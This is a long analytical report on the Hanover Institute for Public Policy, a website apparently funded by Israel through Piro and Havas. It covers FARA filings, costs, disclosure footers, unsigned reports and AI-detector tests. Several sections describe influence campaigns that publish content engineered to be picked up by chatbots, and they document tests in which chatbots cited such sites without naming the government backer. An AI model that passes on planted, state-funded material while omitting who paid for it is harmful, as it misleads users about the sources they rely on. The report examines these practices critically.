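Two of the filed reports complicate this, because the Hanover Institute for Public Policy pages on racial bias in chatbots and on the Rothschilds are dated before 20 July. If Piro was already publishing research then, the money may have come from the April order or from Piro's own funds. But the filing dates are evidence against publication that early. The Project On Government Oversight (2017), a Washington watchdog, told Congress that registrants must file such material within 48 hours of distributing it. Piro filed both pages on 7 August, which would have been on time if they were published on 6 August, but several weeks late if they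 were published on the dates they carry. Those dates may be when somebody drafted the texts, or they may be there to make a new site look older.

The $100,000 order is therefore the only good candidate for the website's budget. The evidence is circumstantial, because The Jerusalem Post found nothing in the filings that reserves either order exclusively for Hanover. The two orders' $1 million total covers everything Piro has disclosed for this client, so it should not be taken as the cost of the institute.

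### What Havas agreed to pay and what it is known to have paid

Several news outlets reported the contracts as if Piro had already been paid. 404 Media called both documents invoices and wrote that Havas "paid" Piro the additional $100,000. Piro would normally send Havas an invoice during or after the work to request payment. The April document went from Havas to Piro, on Havas's letterhead, and lists what Havas agreed to buy. Responsible Statecraft wrote in August that Piro "has received $900,000 from the Israeli government". The forms do not support that claim either, and any payment would have come through Havas.

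In the only statement about payments in its June forms, Piro declared on 2 June that it had neither received money from the client nor spent any on the client's behalf. It also left the budget for informational materials blank, although it had attached a $900,000 work order to another form that evening. Piro may have reasoned that the order set a price for its services as a whole, not a separate budget for materials.

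Payments should become visible later, because registrants have to file a supplemental statement every six months, as the Project On Government Oversight explained. These statements list the money received from each client and the money spent, with dates and recipients. Piro's first six months ended at the beginning of December, and the law allows another 30 days for filing. The list of its filings runs only to 4 September, so it has no such statement. When one appears, it should show how much of the $1 million Havas paid, and payments to a web company or a freelance writer could help to identify who did the work. If a single payment covered both videos and reports, though, the statement would not show the cost of the website.

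Since Piro is the registrant, there is no reason to expect separate accounts for the institute. Piro registered in June, for work that was mostly video. Wullman gives the registration date as August, which would wrongly suggest that Piro took on the whole arrangement for the website.

### Israel's other contracts

Israel has committed far more than Piro's $1 million to Clock Tower X, a company founded by Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager. According to Sludge (2025), a US news site that covers money in politics, Parscale registered on 18 September 2025 for a contract worth $6 million through the end of that year. By August 2026, Responsible Statecraft put the contract at $46.5 million. This arrangement also runs through Havas. Porath traces it to an agreement between Havas and the Israeli Foreign Ministry. An agreement that the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) received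 in June lists Havas Media Network as the foreign principal.

In April 2026, Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* reported that Israel had paid Parscale's firm $9 million and had recently renewed the contract. Those payments were less than a fifth of the $46.5 million contract value reported four months later, part of which presumably covers work still to come.

Parscale's project is also the closest known precedent for Hanover. Axios reports that the team created nine websites with content that AI systems would be likely to pick up. The team built an imitation AI platform to test them and found that it favoured solid sources, a factual tone and tight organization. The Hanover reports have much the same qualities. One site, paxpoint.org, presents Israel as committed to peace and coexistence, and another, factsignal.org, defends the designation of Hamas as a terrorist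 group. Axios searched ChatGPT with language from one of the sites and got no citations to any of them. A later Drop Site investigation, cited by Responsible Statecraft, found that several chatbots did use them.

Clock Tower X runs text-message and digital advertising campaigns for Israel as well as websites, and there is no public breakdown of what the websites alone cost. Comparing the two projects by cost per website, at about $5 million for each of Parscale's and far less for Hanover, is therefore meaningless.

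Havas hired seven American subcontractors for Israel in the year before July 2026, according to Responsible Statecraft. The Quincy Institute (2026), the think tank that publishes the magazine, calculates that Israel has spent more than $100 million on influence in the United States under FARA since 2023. It expects Israel's annual spending to triple between 2024 and 2026 and to be the largest of any country this year. Everything-PR cites a total of $214.6 million for 2016 to 2025, which put Israel tenth. Hanover is a small part of this spending, even if all of Piro's $1 million went to it.

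A similar website, IsraelFact.com, appeared a few weeks after Hanover. In *Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda*, published by the news site Zeteo on 22 September, Thakker (2026) reported that Israel was paying for IsraelFact.com as part of a $1 million effort. IsraelFact.com had published at least 119 articles in a month, each with a question as its headline, such as "How Many Moslems Live in Israel?" Its disclaimer is blunter than Hanover's and begins "Israel pays for this site."

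The $1 million equals the total of Piro's two work orders, and the headlines follow the same formula. That is not enough to attribute IsraelFact to Piro, since $1 million is a round number and Parscale's sites show that other contractors also write for chatbots. If Piro was responsible for both sites, the same two orders might have paid for both, and Hanover's share of the money would be smaller than it now looks.

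### What the filings leave open

The most obvious gap is that no one on the record uses the title of researcher or writer. The July order included research and editorial development, so someone at Piro, or someone Piro hired, should have done both. A person who writes reports for a foreign principal is doing more than clerical work and would normally have to file a short form. The registered staff may have produced the reports themselves with the help of software, or the work may have gone to people outside the company who did not register. The unexplained short forms could also belong to researchers.

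It is just as unclear who edited the reports. Seventy-three appeared in two days, and someone must have approved them unless publication was entirely automatic. Piro's April order included managing a "content review and approval process", which implies that somebody could reject a draft, at least for the videos. The order does not identify that person or establish whether they worked for Piro, Havas, LaPam or the Foreign Ministry.

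Nobody can calculate a reliable cost per report. If the $100,000 July order paid only for the 124 reports that the Guardian counted, each cost about $800, or 18 cents a word. If all $1 million had gone into them, each would have cost about $8,000. Both estimates are probably too high, since the order ran for two months and the count covers only nine days. The $800 estimate would also fall if the order covered other expenses. Tran's fee equals half of the $100,000, but the filings do not connect it to the July order.

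It is also unclear who proposed the institute. Piro had a motive, because by July Rosenberg was advertising Piro's new "AI Story Optimization" service on LinkedIn, and a research website would have been a natural product to sell to an existing client. But the Foreign Ministry could have had the idea itself, since Parscale's team had already built websites of this kind for Israel by April. If Shayovitch is the man Stateline Press describes, the same official was a contact for both contractors. Havas, which hired both companies, could equally have passed the idea from one to the other. No filing mentions the "original founder" who appears on the website.

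## What readers are told about the Israeli backing

Disclosing who is behind a text, such as a government that paid for it, is separate from naming its author. An unsigned advertisement, for example, can still name its sponsor. The Hanover reports have no bylines, but the site discloses the Israeli backing in a notice at the foot of the page and on its About and funding pages. Piro also discloses it by filing copies of the reports with the Justice Department. Readers who look for the backer can find it, but others could easily miss it, and people who meet the reports only through a chatbot may never see the notice.

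### Where the backing appears

The notice at the foot of the Hanover Institute for Public Policy report on racial bias in chatbots begins "This material is distributed by Piro, Inc. on behalf of Havas Media Germany GmbH". It adds that Havas acts "on behalf of the Israel Government Advertising Agency (LaPam)" and refers readers to the Justice Department in Washington for more information. The notice matches Piro's registration, but it covers only distribution. A reader who sees only the notice would not learn who paid for the report, chose its subject or wrote it.

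The About page directs readers back to the footer and to the Justice Department's public register, "where each report is filed", as quoted by 404 Media. The only known description of the funding page comes from NoonPost, which reports that it lists Piro, Havas and LaPam with Piro's registration number. In what is probably the site's most informative disclosure, the institute also explains there that it stopped calling itself "independent", "nonpartisan" and "neutral" after the recorded relationship began.

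It also implies that the institute once used those words. Porath similarly writes that the site at first claimed to have no outside funding. Neither account gives a date for the change. Piro filed a copy of the racial-bias report on 7 August, and the menus in that copy have no entry for funding. NoonPost's article appeared on 18 August. The publisher may have added the funding page between those dates, or linked to it only from another page.

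The filed copies are the hardest of these disclosures for an ordinary reader to use. Each entry in the U.S. Department of Justice list gives the date, the registrant, the foreign principal and the country, but not the institute's name or the title of the report. A reader looking for a particular report has to know that Piro is the registrant and then open the files one at a time.

### What the law requires

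Section 4 of FARA applies to informational materials that an agent sends out for a foreign principal in any form meant to reach two or more people, including websites and leaflets. The materials must carry a "conspicuous statement" that identifies the agent and the principal and mentions that the Justice Department has more information on file. The agent must file copies within 48 hours of starting to send the material out. The law does not require the author's name, so leaving out bylines does not breach it.

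The wording of Hanover's notice is not in doubt, because it follows the Justice Department's suggested text almost exactly. Its placement at the end is more of a problem. FARA lets the Attorney General define "conspicuous", and the department's long-standing regulation treats materials as labelled if they carry the statement conspicuously "at their beginning".

The regulation does not fit websites well, however. It has separate provisions for print, broadcasts and film, and for material not in the form of "prints" it requires only that the statement accompany the material. A web page could count as "prints" or not. In January 2025 the department proposed revising its FARA regulations, including the provisions on labelling. Any final version in force by August 2026 would replace the older wording.

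### Whether a footer is conspicuous

Piro has a reasonable defence of the footer. Website owners usually put legal notices there, and people who want to know who runs a site often look there first. Other agents also use the footer, and YAC News's *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026) quotes a notice worded almost the same as Hanover's in the footer of allyvia.org, one of the sites that Brad Parscale's company Clock Tower X runs for Israel. The Hanover notice is in plain English and includes the word "Israel". Reporters found it quickly, and the About page mentions it.

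Reporters look for funding disclosures, but someone reading the racial-bias report first sees the institute's name, a date, a headline and a box of key findings. The notice about the Israeli backing comes roughly 2,000 words later, after the conclusion, the frequently asked questions, the bibliography, a link to related research, a newsletter form and several menus. The average Hanover report is more than twice as long, so reading straight through to the notice would take almost 20 minutes. Responsible Statecraft called the notice "a small disclaimer".

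The order of the names also makes the Israeli backing harder to notice, because a New York company and a German one come before the Israeli agency. Clock Tower X's *This is how we keep America safe* (2026), a promotional email from April, has a label in capitals that names the State of Israel directly after the distributor. The blunt disclaimer on IsraelFact.com is even clearer.

On balance, the notice is accurate but not conspicuous in the everyday sense. Whether it is legally conspicuous depends on how the department treats web pages. Adding a line under the headline would have taken almost no effort and removed the doubt.

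### How many reports Piro filed

The About page's claim that Piro files each report is hard to reconcile with the department's list. The numbering of Piro's informational materials had reached 25 by the end of 7 August, 36 on 11 August and 38 on 14 August. By 14 August the site had published 124 reports, according to the Guardian's count. Piro next filed on 23 August, submitting 16 items, and the last item on the list, from 4 September, is number 60.

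The site published 73 reports on 12 and 13 August, its busiest two days, so copies were due by 15 August at the latest. Piro made only one filing on the 13th and one on the 14th.

Piro could have met the deadline if the filings of 13 and 14 August contain dozens of reports each. A single filing can contain more than one document, and 404 Media wrote on 25 August that Piro had uploaded copies of each article. But if each filing holds one report, as the racial-bias file does, Piro filed much of the August output late or had not filed it by early September. Anyone could check by counting the reports in the files.

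### The June dates

The site may have been public before it disclosed anything, since some pages have June dates. The racial-bias report, dated 25 June and updated on 6 August, links to a report on anti-Zionism that is also dated 25 June. But Responsible Statecraft wrote that the site started publishing on 6 August, and 404 Media's account puts the launch in late July or later.

If the report was public on 25 June and Piro was distributing it for LaPam, Piro filed its copy almost six weeks late, on 7 August. Piro probably filed no earlier copy, because the numbering of its informational materials starts at 1 on that date. People who read the report in those weeks may also have seen no label, since the filed copy shows the page only as it stood after the August update.

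Publication in June would not by itself prove a breach of FARA's labelling rule, which covers what an agent distributes for a foreign principal. The Jerusalem Post dates Havas's order for the written content to 20 July, while 404 Media dates it to 20 June, five days before the date on the report. If the July date is right, Piro could have built the site at its own expense, as a sample of its work, and taken it to Havas afterwards. It might then have added the footer in the update of 6 August. That defence would be much weaker if the order came in June. Even if it came in July, Piro, which had been registered as LaPam's agent since 2 June, would have to explain why a site that defends Israel was at first a separate venture.

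If somebody simply put a June date on the report later, readers may never have seen it without a label. The date would still make the site look older than it is, and FARA's labelling rule doesn't prevent that. A report dated June looks less like part of a campaign that started in August.

A launch in early August seems more likely, based on the numbering of the filings and the accounts of reporters who looked at the site that month. The best evidence for an earlier public version is that Porath and NoonPost describe claims that the site later dropped, but those claims could have come from a draft. Res, the GEO company, had a copy of the Hanover homepage on its website and removed it after Politico asked for comment, according to Politis. A copy of the institute's site in a public web archive from June or July would settle the question.

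### How a chatbot can lose the notice

A chatbot can pass on a report's findings without its footer, even if nobody intends this. When a chatbot searches the web, the model often receives selected passages instead of whole pages, because long texts are slow and expensive to process. Software that prepares web pages for language models also commonly removes menus and footers, because they repeat across a site and rarely help answer a question.

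A chatbot asked which chatbots are the most biased could draw on the racial-bias report, which has a section under almost exactly that question. The section's first sentence gives the rates at which researchers in one study got antisemitic content out of Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and a Llama model. A chatbot can use that sentence without the rest of the page. The notice about Piro and LaPam has nothing to do with the question, so a system that picks passages for relevance would be unlikely to include it. The user would see the figures next to a link to the Hanover Institute, and would have to open the link and scroll to the bottom of the page to find the disclosure.

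Even if the notice reaches the model, the model may leave it out of a short answer. When the news site Drop Site tested chatbots on paxpoint.org, one of Parscale's sites, in July, some of them mentioned its connection to the Israeli government and others did not, NoonPost reports.

### llms.txt and "AI Story Optimization"

404 Media found an llms.txt file on the Hanover site. Site owners typically use this kind of plain-text file to list their most important pages for language models, with short descriptions and links, so that the models do not have to work through menus and page code. Many ordinary sites have one, especially software documentation sites, and some publishing tools create it automatically, so its presence is only modest evidence of an attempt to influence chatbots. Such a file does not hide anything, and a publisher could even use it to disclose who funds the site. Neither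 404 Media nor Gizmodo, which repeated the finding, mentions whether Hanover's file discloses its funding.

Piro's sales material, *Does AI tell the right story about your brand?*, describes a repeating cycle in which the company studies what AI systems read about a client, measures how often they cite the client and its competitors, and then publishes new material "engineered to be lifted into an answer". The company also deals with damaging items that a model might pick up. Piro claims to have got an almost invisible brand its first AI citation within a week, but does not name the brand or the chatbot.

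Answers that draw on this kind of content will often omit its footer. If a company sells shoes under its own name, the answer will probably still mention the brand, so the omission is not a sign of bad faith. An answer that quotes Hanover would give the institute's name, which offers no hint of Israel or Piro.

By August the wording of Piro's offer had changed, or reporters were quoting another page. Responsible Statecraft quoted a promise of content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility". NoonPost adds that Piro offers to publish this content on the client's own websites or on third-party sites Piro creates, and to revise it after measuring the citations. Hanover fits the second option well. The likeness is too close to dismiss, but it does not prove that LaPam bought the service, which Piro's filings do not mention.

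Res markets a comparable service with the slogan "Get recommended by AI". In a case study that NoonPost cites, Res published about 70 pieces in six weeks for a cybersecurity client. By its own measurements, chatbots went from citing the client on 14% of test questions to 75%. A company's account of its own success is weak evidence, and a cybersecurity niche is probably far easier to fill than the subject of Gaza, on which thousands of news organizations publish every day. Scott Stouffer, the founder of Market Brew, whose software Clock Tower X's contract specifies, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly and that publishers can only make their information easier for it to retrieve.

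### Tests of chatbots

Journalists have published few tests, and readers know little about how they ran them. The table includes two tests of Parscale's sites for comparison.

| Published (2026) | Who tested | Chatbots | Question | Result | Did the answer name the backer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Politico | ChatGPT, Perplexity | Neutral questions about Gaza, the Israeli army, anti-Zionism and antisemitism | Both cited Hanover | Unknown |
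| By 21 August | The Jerusalem Post | Perplexity | "Is the IDF the most moral army?" | Relied heavily on Hanover | Unknown |
| 21 August | Novara Media | ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity | Similar to Politico's | No Hanover citations | Not applicable |
| 25 April | Axios | ChatGPT | About Israel and Hamas, in language from a Parscale site | No citations of Parscale's sites | Not applicable |
| 28 July | Drop Site | Perplexity | Whether closer military cooperation with Israel benefits the United States | A Parscale site was the top source | No |

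NoonPost writes that both chatbots cited Hanover repeatedly in Politico's tests, but that Politico published no overall rate. The rate matters because two citations in three questions would be far more significant than two in 200. Novara Media does not say how many times it tried, so its negative result could come from a handful of attempts.

The Jerusalem Post's question was also close to ideal for Hanover because its wording matched the title of a Hanover report, "Is the IDF the World's Most Moral Army?" Few other publishers are likely to use that phrase as a headline. The result shows that the site can appear in an answer when a user's wording happens to match a title. It is a poor guide to what happens with a broad question about Gaza, for which a search engine has far more sources to choose from.

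Novara Media ran its tests a week after Politico exposed the site. An AI company or search provider could have lowered Hanover's ranking by then, though none has announced doing so. Ordinary variation between searches could also explain the difference. Ynet's Hebrew edition reported that Israeli officials admitted the results so far were unimpressive for the millions invested. The officials were referring to Israel's wider effort to influence chatbots, of which Hanover is a small part.

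The summary at the top of the YAC News article could give the impression that Copilot cited the Hanover reports, because it describes Parscale's contract and those reports together before stating that Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT "have cited the material". The Copilot citations that NoonPost described were of Parscale's sites, and none of the Hanover tests in the table included Copilot. YAC News published the article without a named author and disclosed that it had used Claude for research and drafting, so the summary needs checking against the earlier reports.

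None of the accounts of the Hanover tests records the most important detail, whether ChatGPT or Perplexity told the user about Israel's role. The best available comparison is Drop Site's question about military cooperation. According to YAC News, Perplexity answered yes, with allyvia.org as its top source, and gave no sign that a foreign government had paid for the site. Responsible Statecraft also reports that chatbots frequently cite Parscale's sites without identifying the operation behind them. Hanover's notice is much the same and in the same place, so it is unlikely to do much better.

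A proper test would ask each chatbot a fixed list of questions many times and record its citations and any mention of the funder. To measure Hanover's influence on the answers, NoonPost suggests repeating the questions with the source blocked. A chatbot that cites Hanover alongside five news reports may give the same answer without it.

### Piro's reply

Daniel Rosenberg, Piro's co-founder, defended the work to Politico, saying it put sourced facts on the record and countered misinformation. He gave potential customers a different explanation in a LinkedIn post in July, warning that if AI models do not understand a company's story, "they'll tell someone else's". He also wrote that Piro had spent months working out how chatbots build their answers.

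The two statements are compatible, since a publisher can want its facts to be correct and also want chatbots to repeat them. But Rosenberg's reply to Politico does not address disclosure. A report can favour its client by selecting figures that are all accurate, and readers can allow for that if they know the client is a government.

FARA does not oblige OpenAI or Perplexity to repeat the notice, because neither company is acting for Israel when its chatbot cites a page. Piro could make chatbots more likely to repeat it by mentioning the Israeli funding in the opening paragraph or key findings, which they are most likely to use. It could also add words such as "funded by the Israeli government" wherever the institute's name appears. Chatbots might still omit the disclosure, but users would have a better chance of seeing it than with a notice at the bottom of the page.

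## The institute's reasons for leaving authors unnamed

The footer identifies the government agency behind a Hanover report, but not the people who gathered the evidence and decided what to leave out. On its About page, which 404 Media quotes at length, the institute defends this with an argument that has three premises:

- A finding should "stand or fall on its sources", not on the standing of its author.
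- The subject attracts harassment.
- Publishing without a byline is "the convention at institutional publishers".

It concludes that leaving the researchers unnamed is "a considered editorial position, not an oversight".

Together, the premises form an argument that the risk of naming authors outweighs the benefit to readers. If an author's name gives readers no useful information, even a small risk of harassment is reason enough to withhold it, and a common practice needs no special explanation. If the name is useful, the publisher must also show that the risk outweighs the loss to readers and that a milder measure, such as a pseudonym, would not be enough. The conclusion is modest, since a publisher can think carefully about a policy and still choose a poor one.

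### Judging a finding by its sources

Philosophers have long defended something like the institute's principle. Many standard accounts of reasoning say that rejecting an argument because of who makes it is a fallacy, the ad hominem. A valid deduction from true premises is equally good whether or not it is signed, because readers can check each step. The philosopher Andrew Aberdein accepts this for deductions in *Anonymous Arguments*, although he defends a "virtue theory" of argument, in which the arguer's character usually helps determine how far to trust a conclusion.

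In one of Aberdein's examples, from 1936, the journal *Physical Review* sent a paper by Albert Einstein and a co-author to an anonymous referee. Einstein dismissed the referee's comments as erroneous and took the paper elsewhere. Anyone judging the dispute by reputation would have backed Einstein, but the referee, whom historians have since identified as Howard P. Robertson, was right. The paper eventually appeared with a substantially revised conclusion.

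Anonymity can also make readers fairer, because they may listen to a good argument that they would have ignored had they known who was making it. AIthropology Lab's commentary on Hanover has no individual byline either. Readers lose little by this, since its arguments mostly rest on facts they can look up.

The case for leaving authors unnamed is weaker when readers have to take something on the author's word. Aberdein contrasts two bloggers. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who wrote under his first and middle names, objected in 2020 when *The New York Times* planned to print his surname. He mainly offered arguments, which readers could assess without knowing his surname. *Night Jack*, a British police blog, mainly offered inside knowledge, which was worth much less if the blogger was not really a police officer.

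Hanover's original studies have more in common with the police blog. For *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026), someone searched YouTube and analyzed the 36 most-viewed results that had English captions. An AI model flagged 72 statements that seemed to settle a contested question in the video's own voice, and a stricter check removed 22. Of the remaining 50, 30 matched the Palestinian narrative, 19 matched the Israeli one and one matched neither. The report lists two sources, YouTube and the study itself.

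Readers can check part of this, because the report quotes a dozen statements and names the channels. But it does not list all 36 videos or the 22 rejected statements, and the sorting depended on judgement. One quoted statement, from a Guardian video, is that Israel had killed more than 64,000 Palestinians in Gaza and that the real toll was probably much higher. The report classes this as a verdict on "casualties", which is not on its own list of contested questions. Readers cannot find out who decided to count it, who read the final selection "by hand", or what these people knew about the conflict.

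A second Hanover Institute study requires even more trust from readers. It compares how search results and an online community treat the theory that a hidden financial cabal controls money and governments. In the community, 300 of 690 posts and comments affirmed the theory and 46 rejected it. The report does not name the community or quote any of the posts. The researchers checked by hand the search results that a model had coded as affirming the theory, but the report describes no such check for the 300 posts and comments. It also notes that the share affirming the theory depends on how one counts posts about related conspiracies, and presents the lopsided ratio of affirmations to rejections as the more reliable result.

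Without the antisemitic posts or the name of the forum they came from, readers have to trust the people who did the counting. There may still be good reasons not to reprint the posts or advertise the forum.

### What a name adds

Joshua Habgood-Coote, another philosopher whom Aberdein discusses, splits authorship into four roles. A contributor does work that deserves credit, a writer puts it into words, a spokesperson responds to criticism and retracts the work if necessary, and a guarantor stakes their reputation on it. One person often fills all four roles, but a publisher could give them to different people. An entirely anonymous author can be a contributor and a writer, but not a spokesperson or a guarantor.

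A name also lets readers look into an author's competence. Deciding whether a sentence about 1948 states a fact or a contested verdict takes some knowledge of the history, and a reader might reasonably trust a historian's decision more than a marketing employee's. Names also let a reader who finds a serious error in one report check the same author's other work. Hanover's readers can't do this because they can't tell which of the other 123 reports the same person wrote.

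The funding notice reveals the most important conflict of interest, but a researcher may have others, such as a past job with a ministry or a campaign group. Robert Baker, a critic of anonymous scholarship whom Aberdein cites, pointed out that people sometimes discover such conflicts only after publication, and only because they can identify the author.

In 1895 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* had a scandal over pseudonymous articles. Critics had accused its founding editor, Nathan Smith Davis, of breaching the association's ethics code by accepting advertisements for medicines with undisclosed ingredients. The journal published several pseudonymous defences of Davis, who turned out to have written many of them himself. Readers could not have discovered this by checking the articles' sources. Davis had to resign, and his successors ended anonymous publication.

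Knowing who wrote a report matters most for judging its choice of sources. A report can quote each source accurately and still mislead by omitting others, and readers would have to survey the literature themselves to find out. For example, according to the Guardian count that Wullman relays, someone at Hanover chose to cite the same 2022 study of Facebook comments in 88 of the 124 reports. AIthropology Lab says financial transparency can exist without "epistemic traceability", meaning that readers can know who paid for a finding but not who selected and verified the evidence.

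A byline would not prove that the selection was fair. It is useful only if the person named did the work and can answer questions about it. The International Burke Institute listed many names on its website, including some experts who had never heard of the institute.

But readers can judge a signed report by its sources too. Scientists sign their papers and still expect readers to examine the data. The institute's principle is therefore good advice for readers, but not a reason for a publisher to withhold names. Aberdein's own advice is to give anonymous arguments less credence without dismissing them, and even less where there are grounds to suspect an ulterior motive for the anonymity.

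### Harassment and ways to protect researchers

The claim that the subject attracts harassment is much easier to accept. Canary Mission, an anonymously run website, publishes profiles of students and academics it accuses of hating Israel or Jews. In Australia in early 2024, pro-Palestinian activists circulated the names and other details of about 600 members of a WhatsApp group for Jewish writers, artists and academics. Some members received threats, and later that year the Australian parliament made it a crime to expose people's personal details in this way.

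Hanover mentions no threat to its own researchers in the passage from its About page, but a publisher can take precautions without waiting for one. Aberdein offers a good reason to respect that choice. If only unusually brave people can defend a position in public, fewer positions will be heard, and everyone loses the chance to test the rest.

That argument is less persuasive when the position belongs to a government with a large publicity budget and many writers already defend Israel under their own names. It is stronger for an individual researcher, whose findings could anger the client as well as its critics.

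The writer Will Wilkinson, whom Aberdein quotes, would be suspicious of pseudonymous authors unless the content of their work makes clear why they need secrecy. That need is clear for reports on Gaza or genocide but less obvious for the Hanover report on racial bias in chatbots, which also has no byline. A policy based only on the risk of harassment would presumably allow some researchers to sign.

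The *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, an academic journal that published its first issue in 2021, permits pseudonyms but prefers real names. Francesca Minerva, one of its three editors, created it with the philosophers Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan after she had received death threats and lost job opportunities over an article she had signed. Only six of the 26 articles and replies in its first two volumes were pseudonymous.

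Minerva's original proposal, as Aberdein describes it, included safeguards. The editor would always know who the author was, and peer reviewers would assess the article without knowing. The journal might also give the name to the author's head of department, or publish it once the controversy had died down.

Baker objected that an unscrupulous editor could exploit the system, and others worried that the public would give anonymous articles too much credit. Patrick Stokes argued that a pseudonym may protect researchers from blame for the effects of their work but does not make them less responsible. Aberdein adds that peer review has a poor record of identifying true results and itself relies on anonymous argument, since authors seldom learn who reviewed their work.

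These objections apply more strongly to Hanover, which has no named editor or known outside reviewers. The methods sections of the YouTube and conspiracy-theory studies describe only the researchers' own checks. Somebody at Piro presumably knows who did the research, which could make the researchers what Aberdein calls "broadly anonymous", meaning that a trusted third party, such as an editor, knows who they are. But readers have little reason to trust Piro in that role, because it is selling the work to the client. Singer, McMahan and Minerva, by contrast, have scholarly reputations to lose if they publish a fraud.

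Lasting pseudonyms would have protected Hanover's researchers about as well as omitting bylines, provided the publisher kept their real names secret. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher who has proposed a regulated system of such pseudonyms, argues that the penalty for unpopular speech would fall first on the pseudonym rather than directly on the speaker. A pseudonym can also acquire a reputation. If the same pseudonym had appeared on 40 Hanover reports, a reader who found a bad mistake in one report could have checked the other 39 more carefully.

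A named editor could also have taken the public criticism on the researchers' behalf. The editor would have faced some of the same harassment, which is a real drawback. But Daniel Rosenberg, Piro's co-founder, already defends the firm's work for Israel under his own name.

The public FARA register also limits how much protection a missing byline can give. If Hanover's researchers registered for Piro, anyone can already find their names there, but not which reports they worked on. If they were required to register and did not, fear of harassment would not excuse them, because FARA has no exemption for it.

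### Unsigned work at think tanks and newspapers

The claim about convention is wrong for think tanks, the kind of publisher Hanover most resembles. The Hoover Institution's own press publishes work by its fellows, working groups and affiliated scholars. The Manhattan Institute has conflict-of-interest rules for its fellows, which would mean little to readers who did not know who the fellows were. Brandt's article on the Burke Institute ends with a note that it represents the author's views alone, because the Council on Foreign Relations takes no position on policy, and such a note makes sense only if the article has an identifiable author.

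Hanover has a better case if "institutional publishers" means large public bodies and campaign groups. Wullman mentions that the reports draw heavily on the World Bank, UN agencies and Amnesty International, and such organizations often publish in their own names. Amnesty's reports usually have no individual byline, but readers can look up its leaders and compare a new report with decades of earlier ones. Leaving a report unsigned makes the institution responsible for it instead of the author, so the convention works only when there is an institution that can take responsibility.

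*The Economist*, a British weekly, is a harder case because it publishes journalism on contentious subjects and leaves most of it unsigned. On a page about its editorial practices, archived in October 2021, it gives much the same main reason as Hanover, a belief that "what is written is more important than who writes it". It adds that journalists often work on articles together and that editors may revise them heavily, so a single byline could mislead. The same might be true of Hanover if several people work on each report.

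The page also gives a less flattering explanation for the custom. Early newspapers left articles unsigned partly to make their staffs look larger. James Wilson, the founder of *The Economist*, wrote almost all of its first few issues himself but used "we" throughout. Some of Hanover's original studies also use "we". Without bylines, readers cannot tell how many people produced the 124 reports or how much of the text came from software.

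*The Economist* treats anonymity as a reason for stricter rules: "As an anonymous newspaper, we have to be especially beyond reproach." Its journalists must disclose possible conflicts of interest, and the editor-in-chief keeps a register of their interests and can dismiss those who break the rules. Journalists who come from partisan political jobs must wait before writing about politics or policy in the country where they held those jobs. A research department checks every article before publication, and the magazine aims to correct serious errors openly.

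The same page identified the people in charge. In 2021 the editor-in-chief was Zanny Minton Beddoes, and named trustees had to approve any appointment to that post. The largest shareholder, the investment company Exor, held 43.4% of the shares, excluding the trustees' shares, but the company's rules limited any shareholder to 20% of the votes at a general meeting. Readers who suspected that an owner had influenced an article could therefore see who that owner might be and what limits applied to shareholders.

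The Economist's writers are also only partly anonymous. Special reports name their authors, and journalists appear under their own names in podcasts and videos. *Why The Economist has no bylines* (Kluth, 2008), a staff writer's account, counts readers' letters as another exception, since the magazine passes them on to the article's author. Appointments are public too. When Mark Johnson became Americas editor in November 2026, *Johnson named Americas editor at The Economist* (Roush, 2026) listed his earlier jobs in London, Singapore and Beijing. A reader who doubts the magazine's coverage of the Americas can therefore look up who edits it and that editor's experience.

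*Private Eye*, a British satirical magazine that also leaves its articles unsigned, has an even more familiar editor, Ian Hislop, so readers know who chose to publish an article even if they do not know who wrote it. Tobitt (2026), in *'Timidity is the thing that kills you'*, reported that Hislop had marked 40 years in the job and had no plans to leave.

A new publisher could not easily copy *The Economist*'s anonymity. An assessment in Talking Biz News, a site that covers business journalism, attributes it to a special tradition that other news organizations can hardly borrow. A few weeks was too short for Hanover to build a long record, but it could have named an editor from the first day. Without a named editor, readers cannot tell who applies any rules on its "Mission & Standards" page.

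The institute may still have thought carefully about leaving its researchers unnamed, as it maintains. George Binney Dibblee, a senior figure at the *Manchester Guardian*, argued in 1913 that anonymous journalism was a more powerful political weapon than signed work, partly because "reverence attaches itself more easily to the unknown". A publicity firm could have reached the same conclusion about its own reports. "The Hanover Institute for Public Policy" sounds more authoritative than the name of a Piro employee, and a byline would have let readers look that employee up. Nobody outside the project knows whether Piro or its client reasoned this way. It would have been a sensible commercial reason for the policy, but the About page does not mention it.

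## Whether people or AI wrote the reports

The institute's defence of anonymity depends on there being researchers to protect. The passages 404 Media quotes from its About page mention "researchers", "the author" and "whoever assembled" a finding, but do not specify whether any of these people drafted the text. Two news outlets ran Hanover reports through AI-text detectors, which attributed nearly all of the prose to AI. The institute also published the reports so quickly that it is hard to believe people wrote them. People could still have chosen the questions, run the studies or approved the results.

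### The two tests

In mid-August, Responsible Statecraft analyzed 12 randomly chosen Hanover articles with GPTZero, a popular commercial AI detector. GPTZero flagged 11 as AI-written with "high confidence" and the other with "moderate confidence". About a week later, 404 Media reported a test of three articles with a rival detector, Pangram, which classified everything except the bibliographies as AI-written. 404 Media also says the images are AI-generated, but doesn't describe testing them. Gizmodo could not confirm AI authorship and doesn't report running a detector.

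Neither outlet listed the articles it tested, so nobody can repeat the tests exactly. Responsible Statecraft did not explain how it drew its random sample, and 404 Media did not explain why it picked its three articles. Some articles may have been in both samples.

The exception for the bibliographies is weak evidence that a person worked on the reports. A bibliography is mostly names, titles and journal details that other people wrote, so it would look much the same whether a researcher or a program compiled it.

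### How the detectors work

The simplest kind of detector uses the probability a language model gives each word based on the words before it. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes a detector that averages the logarithms of these probabilities over a text and treats a high average as a sign of AI. This method can mistake a person's predictable writing for AI text.

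GPTZero and Pangram are both neural networks trained on large collections of human and AI texts to tell the two apart. Pangram's developers matched human texts with closely similar AI ones, which should push the network to learn differences in style rather than subject. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) explains that Pangram also scores a text in segments before giving it an overall label. Pangram can therefore score a bibliography separately from the report above it.

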